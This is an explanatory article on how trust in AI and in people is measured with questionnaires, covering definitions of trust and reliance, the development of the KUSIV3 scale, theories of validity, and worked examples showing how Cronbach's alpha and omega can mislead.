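# Trust questionnaires in computer science: reliability, validity and the cost of unvalidated scales

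## What a trust questionnaire tries to measure

A trust questionnaire is a set of statements that people rate to show how far they trust a person, an organisation or a machine. Psychologists were using them in the 1960s to study trust between people. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics, software engineering and explainable AI (the attempt to show people why a system produced its output) later applied the method to machines. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. Many research teams write their own statements for a single study or reword existing ones, and few test whether the answers reflect trust.

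Scharowski and colleagues used a trust questionnaire in a typical way. They showed 1,485 US residents videos of AI systems. Each participant saw a video of a self-driving car and one of two chatbot videos. In one, a chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. In the other, a chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, participants rated the twelve statements of the Jian scale, a questionnaire about automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). One of the statements is "I am confident in the system", which the researchers changed to "I am confident in the AI".

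If a viewer of the first chatbot marks 6, the researchers want the 6 to represent the viewer's trust, which nobody can observe. They have to assume that trust in a chatbot is definite enough for a person to have more or less of it, and that the viewer marked 6 because of trust rather than good mood, politeness or a liking for chatbots in general.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

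Vulnerability separates trust from predictability, cooperation and confidence. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague without trust, only because a manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which involves seeing a risk and going ahead anyway, from the confidence of people who leave the house without considering what might go wrong.

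This last distinction matters for the chatbot video because viewers rated a statement about confidence and saw little at stake. They rated the risk in the accurate chatbot's video at about 8 out of 100 on average, compared with 89 for a video in which a self-driving car seems not to slow down for a pedestrian. Under the 1995 definition, a rating of 6 for that chatbot may reflect confidence and very little trust.

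Mayer and colleagues then identified three qualities that make a party trusted. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, so a person may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. A mentor needs all three, because an able and honest mentor with no attachment to a junior employee might still pass on the employee's confessed mistakes. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity and which matters most when they know little about the other party.

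In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See applied these ideas to machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. According to Scharowski and colleagues, this is the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Lee and See deliberately changed "willingness" to "attitude". They place beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in a sequence, each feeding the next. A willingness to be vulnerable is an intention, whereas trust, as an attitude, comes one step earlier and may not lead to an intention. They also replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with qualities that suit machines better: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it).

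Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, because trust implies the possibility of betrayal and a system without consciousness cannot betray anyone (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*). This objection is less of a problem for questionnaires than it might seem, because they record the user's attitude, and people can hold an attitude towards a thing that does not merit it. It is more of a problem for statements about a system's intentions or integrity, which some respondents may read as statements about the company behind it.

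Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trusted party that would justify trust, such as a chatbot's accuracy. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of those properties. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how people form this estimate from cues, such as a visible error or a certificate. The estimate is accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and the person notices them and uses them well. Two people can therefore judge the same system differently if one relies on experience and the other on a label.

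Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task. A person who has high trust in a system may still do a job alone when a mistake would be serious. Time pressure or conformity can make people rely on a system they do not trust.

The four can differ from one another in a single case. For example, a student with a circuit problem due at eight in the morning asks a chatbot that gets four in ten such problems wrong. Its actual trustworthiness for this task is poor. The student has watched it solve a few easy problems and rates its competence highly, so its perceived trustworthiness is high. But the student is wary of all machines and does not really expect the answer to help, so trust is low. Reliance is nevertheless complete, because at two in the morning, with nobody else awake, the student copies the answer. A researcher who asked about competence, one who asked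 about expected help and one who counted copied answers could each publish a figure for "trust", and the figures would disagree.

The example is invented, but parts of it have turned up in interviews. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students doubted AI systems but used them heavily because the systems were always available and did not judge. One called AI terrible at maths but still used it late at night when there was no one else to ask. With only eight interviews and self-reported reliance, the study can show that trust and reliance sometimes differ, but not how common this is.

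Stack Overflow's 2025 survey suggests that programmers commonly use, or plan to use, AI tools they distrust. In the survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them distrusted tools they used or planned to use. Baltes and colleagues accordingly criticise software engineering studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept generated code.

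Distrust is a person's expectation that another party will fail or harm them. Researchers dispute whether it is the same as low trust, because someone who has never used a chatbot might expect neither help nor harm from it. Lee and See use the word differently, to mean trust that falls short of what a system can do. A pilot who only moderately trusts an excellent autopilot distrusts it in this sense, even though the pilot expects no harm from it.

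### From answers to a score

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people say. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Each statement in a questionnaire is an item. Researchers combine the answers to a set of items, called a scale, into a score, usually by averaging them. Scales contain several items because any single answer depends partly on accidents of wording and attention, and averaging partly cancels these out.

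Researchers often word some items in a trust questionnaire so that agreement indicates distrust, for example "I am wary of the system". They reverse-score these items, which means flipping the answers before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 7, they subtract the answer from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. If a viewer gives 6, 5 and 6 to three favourable items and 2 to the item about wariness, the score is the average of 6, 5, 6 and 6, which is 5.75. Without flipping the last answer, it would be 4.75. Five of the twelve items in the Jian scale are worded unfavourably. Researchers who flip these answers assume that disagreeing with a statement of distrust amounts to expressing trust.

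Answers to a questionnaire can be averaged into one score even if the items measure different things. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how warnings affect people who look up health questions, took eleven items from a scale about technology for legal advice and reworded them for AI assistants. It averaged the answers into a single score that covers both beliefs about the assistants and intentions to follow their advice or share information with them. The researchers wanted a broad measure and described it as one, but a person who thinks highly of an assistant and would never tell it anything private can get the same score as a person who doubts it and shares freely.

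### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. If people rated a chatbot 6 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday without learning anything new about it, most of what the scale recorded would be noise. Researchers can check this by asking the same people twice. More often they ask once and calculate how strongly answers to different items correlate, which gives a coefficient that normally lies between 0 and 1.

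Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct they are meant to measure. A kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything is consistent but always wrong. A questionnaire can give consistent scores even when its items have no meaning. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) discusses three experiments in which Andrew Maul deliberately produced this result. Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with the meaningless word "gavagai". The answers of 400 people had a reliability coefficient of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. He then used items made of Latin placeholder text, and finally items that had only a number and no words. Both versions reached 0.96.

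To find out where the consistency came from, Arias and colleagues gave the gavagai items to 610 people and asked whether the word had meant anything to them. About 81% had supplied their own meaning and, presumably, answered eight nearly identical items in line with it. In a second study, 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives, and the pattern came from their answering habits: some kept to the middle of the scale, some disagreed with everything and some answered more or less at random. Arias and colleagues blame the inference from tidy statistics to a real attribute, not the statistics themselves, which do what they are designed to do. Similarly, a team that rewords a trust scale and reports only a high coefficient has shown that people answered consistently, but not what their answers were about.

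Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, and psychologists have names for its main forms. Content validity means the items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Construct validity means the scores behave as the theory of the construct predicts, for instance that items group together as expected. Convergent validity means the scores correlate with other measures of the same construct or a closely related one. Discriminant validity, which some authors call divergent validity, means the scores do not correlate too strongly with measures of different constructs. Criterion validity means the scores match something outside the questionnaire that they should match, such as later reliance.

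Scharowski and colleagues looked for several of these at once. They gave viewers a second trust scale, which should agree with the first, and a mood questionnaire, which should agree much less. They used the faulty chatbot and the faulty car as a criterion, since a trust scale would be useless if its scores did not distinguish them from the competent versions.

Evidence that a trust scale is valid applies to a particular use of its scores. A scale that distinguishes a chatbot with absurd answers from one with correct answers may not distinguish two good chatbots or predict who will follow medical advice. Researchers need to check validity again when they change the wording or survey a new kind of respondent.

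### What people use the scores for

Designers and researchers consult trust scores when they decide whether an explanation, a warning or a new interface has helped. In *Show me the evidence*, for example, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess the verdicts of an AI fact-checker. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some no explanation. To measure reliance, the study had participants choose, for each claim, between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Participants reported their trust separately. The researchers needed separate measures to see that participants who reported more trust made more use of the AI's explanations, while those who reported less made more use of the underlying evidence.

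A higher trust score can be a worse result, because people can trust a system too much. Lee and See's review opens with cases of this, including the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust a system too little, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. The remedy for both is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that when a system's capability changes a lot, trust in it should change a lot too. Calibrated trust in a bad system is low, and Scharowski and colleagues argue that active distrust is then warranted.

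An average trust score can hide whether users trust correct advice more than wrong advice. Suppose an AI adviser is right half the time, and users rate their trust in each piece of advice at 4.5 out of 7, whether it is right or wrong. Adding a smoothly written explanation raises every rating to 5.5. Adding one that shows the system's reasoning raises ratings to 5.5 for correct advice but lowers them to 3.5 for wrong advice, so the average stays at 4.5. A team that compared averages would discard the second explanation, although only the second helps users tell good advice from bad.

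For this reason *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, warns against treating a high or low trust score as a sign of good judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, want researchers to count directly how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). They found 22 experiments that did so, and 20 of these also collected subjective ratings. Such counts cannot show whether people accepted advice because they expected it to be good or because they were in a hurry. A trust questionnaire could help show this if its scores are valid.

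## How psychologists develop and test a trust scale

Psychologists develop and test a trust scale over several studies because no single test can show that its scores are valid. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into nine steps. Researchers write the items and check their content, use survey data to choose among them, then test the finished scale on new data.

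The Interpersonal Trust Short Scale, known by its German abbreviation KUSIV3, is a convenient example because its developers published the items, samples and results. Its three items measure trust in people in general and take about 30 seconds to answer. The German original appeared in the working paper *Kurzskala zur Messung des zwischenmenschlichen Vertrauens* (2012). *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* (Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues, 2021) describes the English version and compares it with the German one.

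### From a definition to a list of items

Researchers start by defining the construct, since the definition determines which items belong in the scale. For example, a scale that measures trust in a chatbot is too narrow if it covers only accuracy, because it misses the worry that the company behind the chatbot will misuse what people type. An item about enjoying the conversation would make the scale too broad, because it would raise the scores of people who find the chatbot amusing but don't trust it more. Boateng and colleagues also advise researchers to look for an existing scale before developing one, and to justify a new scale if a similar one exists.

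The definition should also specify how the items relate to the construct. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) distinguishes reflective constructs, which affect the answers to every item, from formative constructs, which the items together define. Developers of trust scales usually treat trust as reflective, so they expect the answers to correlate. An index of hardship based on job loss, illness and debt is formative, and it can be a good index even if the three rarely occur together.

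For KUSIV3, Nießen and colleagues describe interpersonal trust as the extent to which a person finds other people, both strangers and acquaintances, credible and expects good outcomes from dealing with them. They argue that a new scale was needed because some existing short scales mix different kinds of trust, for instance by adding an item about strangers to items about people in general.

The next step is to write many more items than the scale needs. Items can come from theory and existing scales, or from interviews with people like those who will fill in the questionnaire, and Boateng and colleagues recommend using both. They suggest a pool at least twice as long as the planned scale, while other specialists recommend five times as long, which means 24 to 60 items for a twelve-item scale. Some items should be only loosely related to the construct, because researchers will use later tests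 to remove those that do not belong.

Wording matters because people who find a question tiring may settle for any passable answer. Questions with two or three answer options produce less reliable answers than questions with five to seven, and having more than seven options improves reliability little.

Five to seven experts then judge whether each item is relevant and whether the items together cover the definition. The researchers also interview 5 to 15 ordinary respondents, in two or three rounds, and ask them to think aloud as they answer. They might learn that some people take "The system is dependable" to mean that the website rarely crashes.

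Translated items need a similar check. Two professional translators independently translated KUSIV3 into British and American English, then agreed on the final wording with a group of psychologists and a specialist in questionnaire translation. The English items are "I am convinced that most people have good intentions", "You can't rely on anyone these days" and "In general, people can be trusted." Agreement with the second item indicates a lack of trust.

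Respondents answer from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("completely agree"). Researchers reverse-score item 2 by subtracting the answer from 6, then average the three numbers. Someone who answers 4, 2 and 3 scores 3.67, the average of 4, 4 and 3.

### Testing the items on samples of people

Researchers use a first survey to choose among the items. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in total. Researchers drop items that hardly correlate with the rest and use an exploratory factor analysis to see how the others group together. The German developers of KUSIV3 took their items from existing surveys and trust scales and reworded some of them. After such an analysis, they discarded items about trust in one particular area of life.

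Researchers run a second survey to test whether the grouping holds, either with new people or with the same people at least three months later. The grouping found in one set of answers is partly due to chance, so testing it on the same answers would confirm it too easily. Gren and Goldman (2016), in *Useful Statistical Methods for Human Factors Research in Software Engineering*, warn other software engineering researchers against this mistake.

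In January 2018, Nießen and colleagues surveyed 508 people in the UK and 513 in Germany through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. They removed people who spent less than a second per item on average, and people whose answers hardly varied or formed very unusual patterns. This left 468 in the UK and 474 in Germany.

The test of structure is weak with only three items, because a model with one underlying variable has enough free parameters to reproduce their correlations exactly. The model therefore could not have fitted poorly in either country. The correlations are more informative. In the UK, items 1 and 3 correlated at 0.62, but item 2 correlated with them at only 0.34 and 0.28. Nießen and colleagues suggest that some people tend to agree with any statement, which weakens the correlation between favourable and unfavourable items.

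To estimate reliability, they calculated Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega from the answers given at one sitting. Alpha and omega were 0.67 and 0.69 in the UK, and 0.73 and 0.75 in Germany. They also surveyed 111 of the British respondents again after about 28 days and 117 of the Germans after about 20 days. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.78 in the UK and 0.79 in Germany. Trust in people in general should change little in a month, so a low correlation would have pointed to measurement error. A low correlation would be harder to interpret for trust in a chatbot, because a month of using it might have changed how much people trust it.

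### Relations with other measures

Evidence about structure and reliability leaves open whether the items measure trust. For this, researchers predict how the scores should relate to other things and then check. Nießen and colleagues expected a positive correlation with agreeableness, a personality trait that many psychologists think includes trust. They also expected trusting people to be more optimistic, more satisfied with life and healthier. The correlations were:

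| Measure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Emotional stability | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Self-rated health | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Tendency to exaggerate one's good qualities | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Openness to new ideas and experiences | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The pattern fits the predictions, but it would also fit a scale that partly measured optimism, since the scores correlated with optimism at least as strongly as with agreeableness. A second trust scale or a record of behaviour could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the survey included neither. The results show that KUSIV3 scores relate to other self-reports much as trust should, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of behaviour.

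### Comparing groups and publishing norms

Before they compare groups, such as British and German respondents, researchers test measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to trust in the same way in each group. If the items are equally closely tied to trust in both groups, researchers can compare the groups' correlations. To compare averages, they also need British and German respondents with the same level of trust to give the same answers on average.

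KUSIV3 passed the first test but failed the second because of item 1, which asks about good intentions. British respondents scored 0.18 points higher than Germans on item 2 (after reversal) and on item 3, but only 0.04 higher on item 1. Germans apparently agree with item 1 more readily than their other answers would suggest. Averaging all three items therefore gives a gap of 0.13 points. Nießen and colleagues could still compare the countries by using a statistical model that allows for the difference in item 1.

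In a 2020 BioMed Central blog post about the study, *Interpersonal Trust is Highly Relevant in Society*, the researchers wrote that average responses can be compared between the countries "without bias". This goes further than their results, because the average includes item 1. The discrepancy is small here, but researchers looking for a difference of a tenth of a point could easily mistake it for a finding.

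Finally, developers publish the exact wording and norms, which are typical scores for interpreting results. The average KUSIV3 score was 3.20 in the UK and 3.07 in Germany. British respondents aged 18 to 29 averaged 2.96, and those aged 50 to 69 averaged 3.32. A score of 3.2 is therefore ordinary for a British adult and a little high for a young one. But the British retest correlation implies that one person's score is uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction, which is too imprecise for judging individuals. The developers recommend the scale for research only.

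### Three older ways to measure trust

Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, published in 1967, contained 25 items about trust and 15 filler items. Rotter defined trust as an expectation that one can rely on another person's or group's word or promise. The scale measures this expectation as a personality trait that people bring to their dealings with anyone. Researchers translated all or some of the items into several languages, and later surveys borrowed from them. According to Nießen and colleagues, however, the items also cover things other than interpersonal trust.

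In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) measured trust in one particular person by surveying established couples. They divided trust into three parts. Predictability concerns how consistently a partner behaves, dependability concerns the partner's character, and faith is confidence that the partner will keep caring in an uncertain future. Researchers can score each part separately or add the scores together.

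Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel called the original study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants for firm conclusions. Rempel still thinks the scale has held up well, and some later evidence supports this. In a study of 35 couples who discussed a problem in their relationship, trust was related to how they explained each other's behaviour, even after the researchers accounted for relationship satisfaction. This suggests that the scale measures more than happiness with a partner.

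Rempel attributes the scale's success to the nature of trust, arguing that very different items can measure it as long as they capture how confident people are in an expected outcome, and that researchers can fit the content to their subject. If so, writing new items for each study is less risky than the formal procedure implies. But researchers still have to check whether respondents read the items as questions about confidence, since the "gavagai" experiments showed that people may supply their own meaning.

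Large surveys often use a single question instead of a scale, asking people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The General Social Survey in the United States has used this question almost continuously since 1972, and about 40% of respondents up to the mid-1990s chose the trusting answer. Economists and political scientists have used the answers to study growth, corruption and social decline. Nießen and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Lundmark and colleagues (2016), which found that answers were more valid when people chose from a scale with several points than when they chose between two options.

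Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) tested what the question predicts in *Measuring Trust*. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and a few weeks later 196 students played two games for real money. In one game, a sender could pass up to $15 to a partner. The experimenters doubled the money, and the partner decided how much to return. They used the amount sent to measure trusting behaviour and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. In the other game, students said how much they valued an addressed envelope containing $10 that an experimenter would drop in a public place. A high value implied confidence that a stranger would return it.

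None of ten general questions about trust correlated significantly with trusting choices in either game. Specific questions did better. An index of past behaviour, such as lending money and leaving a door unlocked, correlated at 0.22 with the amount sent, and two questions about trusting strangers also predicted it. An index of general trust questions, including the one about most people, did predict students' own trustworthiness, correlating at 0.34 with the amount the same student returned as a partner. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others partly by themselves, so an honest person asked about most people thinks of honest people.

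The sample was small, and Glaeser and colleagues do not rule out a weak link between general questions and trusting behaviour. Sending money is also an act of reliance, which can differ from trust even when the question measures trust well. Still, Weber, McEvily and Radzevick cite other experiments that also found little relation between survey answers and behaviour in such games. Little evidence supports using the question to predict who will take a risk on someone else.

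### What makes a scale valid

Psychologists disagree about what this testing can establish. In an influential 1955 account, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl placed each construct in a network of theoretical claims, such as that trust falls after a betrayal and that trusting people lend more. Researchers test a scale by using its scores to test those claims. If a prediction fails, either the scale or the theory may be wrong, and researchers need more studies to find out which. *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research* (Flake, Pek and Hehman, 2017) follows this tradition and describes validation as a process that continues whenever researchers use a scale in a new setting.

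In a 1995 passage that Gren and Goldman quote, Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, not of the test itself. He held that the right interpretation depends on who answers and in what circumstances. A survey researcher might therefore be right to compare the average trust of two age groups with KUSIV3, while an employer would be wrong to reject an applicant because of a low score.

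Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). Under their definition, a scale is a valid measure of trust if trust exists and differences in trust cause differences in the scores. Correlations may serve as evidence of this, but they do not make a scale valid. For example, a scale that measured optimism instead of trust could still correlate with life satisfaction and health as a trust scale should.

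These accounts interpret the results of the Harvard games differently. For Cronbach and Meehl, the failure to predict trusting choices would be a reason to revise either the "most people" question or the theory that links trust to risk-taking. Messick's approach would allow researchers to use the answers to estimate how trustworthy a population is, if they had evidence for that use, but not to predict who will lend money. Under the 2004 definition, the question's validity depends on how people arrive at their answers. If they base them on how honest they are themselves, differences in honesty cause the differences in scores, and the question measures honesty instead of trust, even if the answers are useful.

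This last definition is the hardest to satisfy, because researchers need to explain how trust leads someone to mark a 5 instead of a 3. Experiments can help, but they rarely change trust alone. When Scharowski and colleagues showed people a chatbot that gave absurd answers, they may have lowered viewers' trust in the chatbot, their opinion of its competence and how much they liked it, so a lower score could come from any of the three. Messick's approach is the most practical starting point for a team that wants to use a trust scale, because the team can decide what it intends to conclude from the scores and look for evidence about that conclusion.

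### How often psychologists follow the procedure

Psychologists often skip much of this work. Flake and colleagues examined 35 articles from the 2014 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in the field. The articles contained 433 different scales, and 30% had a single item. Only 53% came with a reference to an earlier source. Researchers had modified 19% of those, often without new evidence that the changed version was valid.

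Flake and colleagues then looked at the 301 scales with more than one item:

| Evidence reported | Scales with a cited source (177) | Scales without one (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 21% | 2% |
| Reliability only | 61% | 78% |
| Neither | 18% | 19% |

Scales with no published history had the least evidence, although they needed it most. In 18 cases, authors merged several scales into one and justified this only by a high alpha, although alpha can be high when the items measure different things. Many studies compared populations such as age groups or cultures, but only one tested measurement invariance. Flake and colleagues read only the method sections, so they may have missed evidence elsewhere in the articles. They suggest that a likely cause of these shortcomings is that few graduate programmes in psychology offered a full course on measurement.

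Missing evidence does not prove that a scale is bad, so Hussey and Hughes (2020) tested well-known questionnaires themselves in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*. They used data from 144,496 online sessions to examine 15 questionnaires containing 26 scales. By internal consistency alone, which is what most researchers report, 88% of the scales looked good. All 26 gave stable scores when people took them again, and 73% had an acceptable factor structure. The scales did worst on the tests that researchers report least, which check for invariance between men and women and between younger and older people. Only one scale (4%) passed these as well as the other tests.

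The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputed this conclusion in a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, *hidden invalidity of personality measures*, written before the paper appeared in print. Schimmack objected that Hussey and Hughes ignored convergent and discriminant validity, so they could not say whether the scales measured the right things. In another post on the blog, *measurement invariance*, Schimmack analysed a personality questionnaire that Hussey and Hughes had criticised. A simple model fitted the answers badly, with a fit index of 0.734, where 1 is perfect. When Schimmack allowed for people's habits of answering, the index rose to 0.953.

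Schimmack's result makes the 4% figure a poor estimate of how many scales are valid. But Hussey and Hughes had a reason to use simple models, because most researchers add up or average the answers, which assumes that a simple model is correct. A scale can contain good information about a trait while its average also reflects how readily people agree with statements. Researchers who only compute the average do not benefit from the better model.

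*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* later found similar habits in experiments. It reviewed 348 manipulations, or attempts to change people's thoughts or feelings, from the 2017 issues of the journal that Flake and colleagues had examined. Experimenters had invented the vast majority for a single study, without testing beforehand that they worked. An untested manipulation is a poor way to check a trust scale. If a story meant to reduce trust leaves the scores unchanged, either the story or the scale may be at fault.

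Even studies that set out to develop scales often have weaknesses. *Scale development*, a review of such studies, counted the weaknesses that researchers acknowledged in their own work. In 64% of the studies, they reported using a convenience sample or one whose members were too alike, which makes it hard to know whether the scale works for other people. In 20%, they called for stronger evidence of validity or reliability.

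Trust research also has many competing scales. In *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024) note that the variety of definitions and scales makes it difficult to compare studies or choose a questionnaire. McEvily and Tortoriello reviewed measures of trust between people in 2011. Razin and Feigh similarly reviewed questionnaires about trust in automation and robots, and found that the quality of validation varied widely.

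## What reliability coefficients and factor models show

The evidence psychologists most often report about a questionnaire is a reliability coefficient, usually Cronbach's alpha. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We’ll Take It From Here*, examined 118 articles that reported such a coefficient in three leading psychology journals and found that 92% used alpha alone. A high alpha is not evidence that the items all measure one thing, though readers can easily take it that way. The explanation starts with how psychologists model a single answer.

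### A model of one answer

Psychologists usually describe an answer with this equation:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer to an item such as "I am confident in the AI". The other terms are:

- η (eta) is the person's level of the construct, in this case trust, measured in standard deviations above or below the average.
- τ (tau), the intercept, is the typical answer of someone with average trust.
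- λ (lambda), the loading, is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one standard deviation.
- ε (epsilon), the error, covers everything else that affects the answer.

Suppose the item is answered on a scale from 1 to 7 and has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1.5. A viewer whose trust is one standard deviation above average should answer 5.5. If the viewer marks 6, the error is 0.5. The cause might be a lapse of attention, or something that would recur whenever the viewer answered the item, such as a liking for the word "confident".

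Few people agree with an item such as "I would trust the AI with my life", so it has a low intercept. An item such as "The AI answers quickly" has a low loading because people agree with it whether or not they trust the system.

Researchers see only the answers, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. They often standardise the answers first, so that each item has a variance of 1. A loading is then the correlation between the item and the construct. If an item has a loading of 0.8, the construct explains 0.64 (0.8 squared) of its variance, and the other 0.36 is its error variance, written θ (theta). Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

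The calculation is the same whether η is trust, optimism or a habit of ticking high numbers.

### Alpha and omega

Alpha and omega are both estimates of reliability from answers given at one sitting. If all items have the same variance, the formula for alpha is:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their mean correlation. For example, the three English items of KUSIV3, the short scale of trust in other people, had a mean correlation of 0.41 in the UK. The formula gives 0.68, close to the 0.67 that the developers published.

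The formula for McDonald's omega, for items that measure one construct, uses the loadings:

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all items". The top of the fraction is the variance that the construct contributes to the total score, and the bottom is all the variance in the total score.

Suppose a scale has three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The loadings add up to 2, which gives 4 when squared. The error variances are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.84, which add up to 1.56. Omega is therefore 4 / (4 + 1.56), or about 0.72. The correlations between the items are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.427, so alpha is 1.28 / 1.853, or about 0.69.

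Alpha is lower because its formula does not account for differences between the loadings. The construct contributes 0.64, 0.64 and 0.16 to the variances of the three items, a total of 1.44. The formula for alpha in effect replaces each of these with the mean correlation, which gives a total of 1.28. The difference between the two totals, 0.16, divided by the total variance of 5.56, is the difference of 0.03 between the two coefficients. If all three loadings were equal, alpha and omega would be equal.

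Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. McNeish wants researchers to abandon alpha and cites a simulation in which it was too low by as much as 20%, so a scale with a true reliability of 0.70 would score in the mid-0.50s. The error is largest for scales with few items. *Part II*, Sijtsma and Pfadt's (2021) sequel to an earlier critique of alpha, defends the coefficient as a cautious estimate that errs on the low side. It argues that no statistical model fits real answers perfectly, so unequal loadings are a poor reason to discard alpha. Critics reply that alpha can also be too high when items share errors, such as from similar wording. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that the theory behind alpha rules out such errors by definition. This is mathematically correct but little help to a researcher whose items do share wording.

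According to *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP*, omega approximates reliability only if a one-construct model fits the answers acceptably, and alpha is usually only slightly too low when the items measure one construct. The choice between omega and alpha therefore matters less than whether the items measure one construct, which neither coefficient can establish.

### High alpha with two unrelated constructs

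Suppose a twelve-item questionnaire about a chatbot has seven items about the accuracy of its answers and five about how the company handles users' data. Items in the same set correlate at 0.6. The two sets are uncorrelated, so people who find the chatbot accurate are no more likely than others to approve of how the company handles data.

Twelve items, seven on accuracy and five on data handling, form 66 pairs. The 21 accuracy pairs and 10 data-handling pairs each have a correlation of 0.6, and the 35 mixed pairs have a correlation of 0. The mean correlation is 31 × 0.6 / 66, or 0.28, and alpha is 3.38 / 4.10, or about 0.82. Many researchers would accept this as good reliability and report a single trust score. But someone who averages 6 on accuracy and 2 on data handling would get the same score, 4.33, as someone who averages 3 on accuracy and 6.2 on data handling.

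If items from different sets correlate at 0.4 instead of zero, the mean correlation rises to 0.49 and alpha to about 0.92. The questionnaire still measures two things, though they are now related.

Alpha cannot reveal the two sets because, as Sijtsma and Pfadt explain, it depends only on the average relationship between items. The evidence for separate constructs is in how the correlations vary around that average. Twelve items that all correlated at 0.28 would also have an alpha of 0.82.

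Alpha can also be low when a score is highly repeatable. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. The three are almost unrelated, so alpha would be close to zero, but repeated measurements would give nearly the same total. In the chatbot example with unrelated sets, alpha is 0.82, but the total score has a reliability of about 0.90 if all the error variance is random. Alpha then makes the score look less repeatable than it is, and may also lead readers to think the score measures one thing.

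Replacing alpha with omega does not solve the problem by itself. If researchers assume one construct and calculate omega for the version in which the sets correlate, they also get about 0.92. They would need hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from a factor common to all the items. Razin and Feigh give a minimum of 0.65 to 0.70 for it. If all twelve items depend equally on that common factor, hierarchical omega is zero for the unrelated sets and about 0.75 for the related ones.

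### Long scales and redundant items

Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of symptom questionnaires, cites a calculation by Cortina for a scale that covers three unrelated topics, where items on the same topic correlate at 0.30. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, even though the longer scale still covers three unrelated topics.

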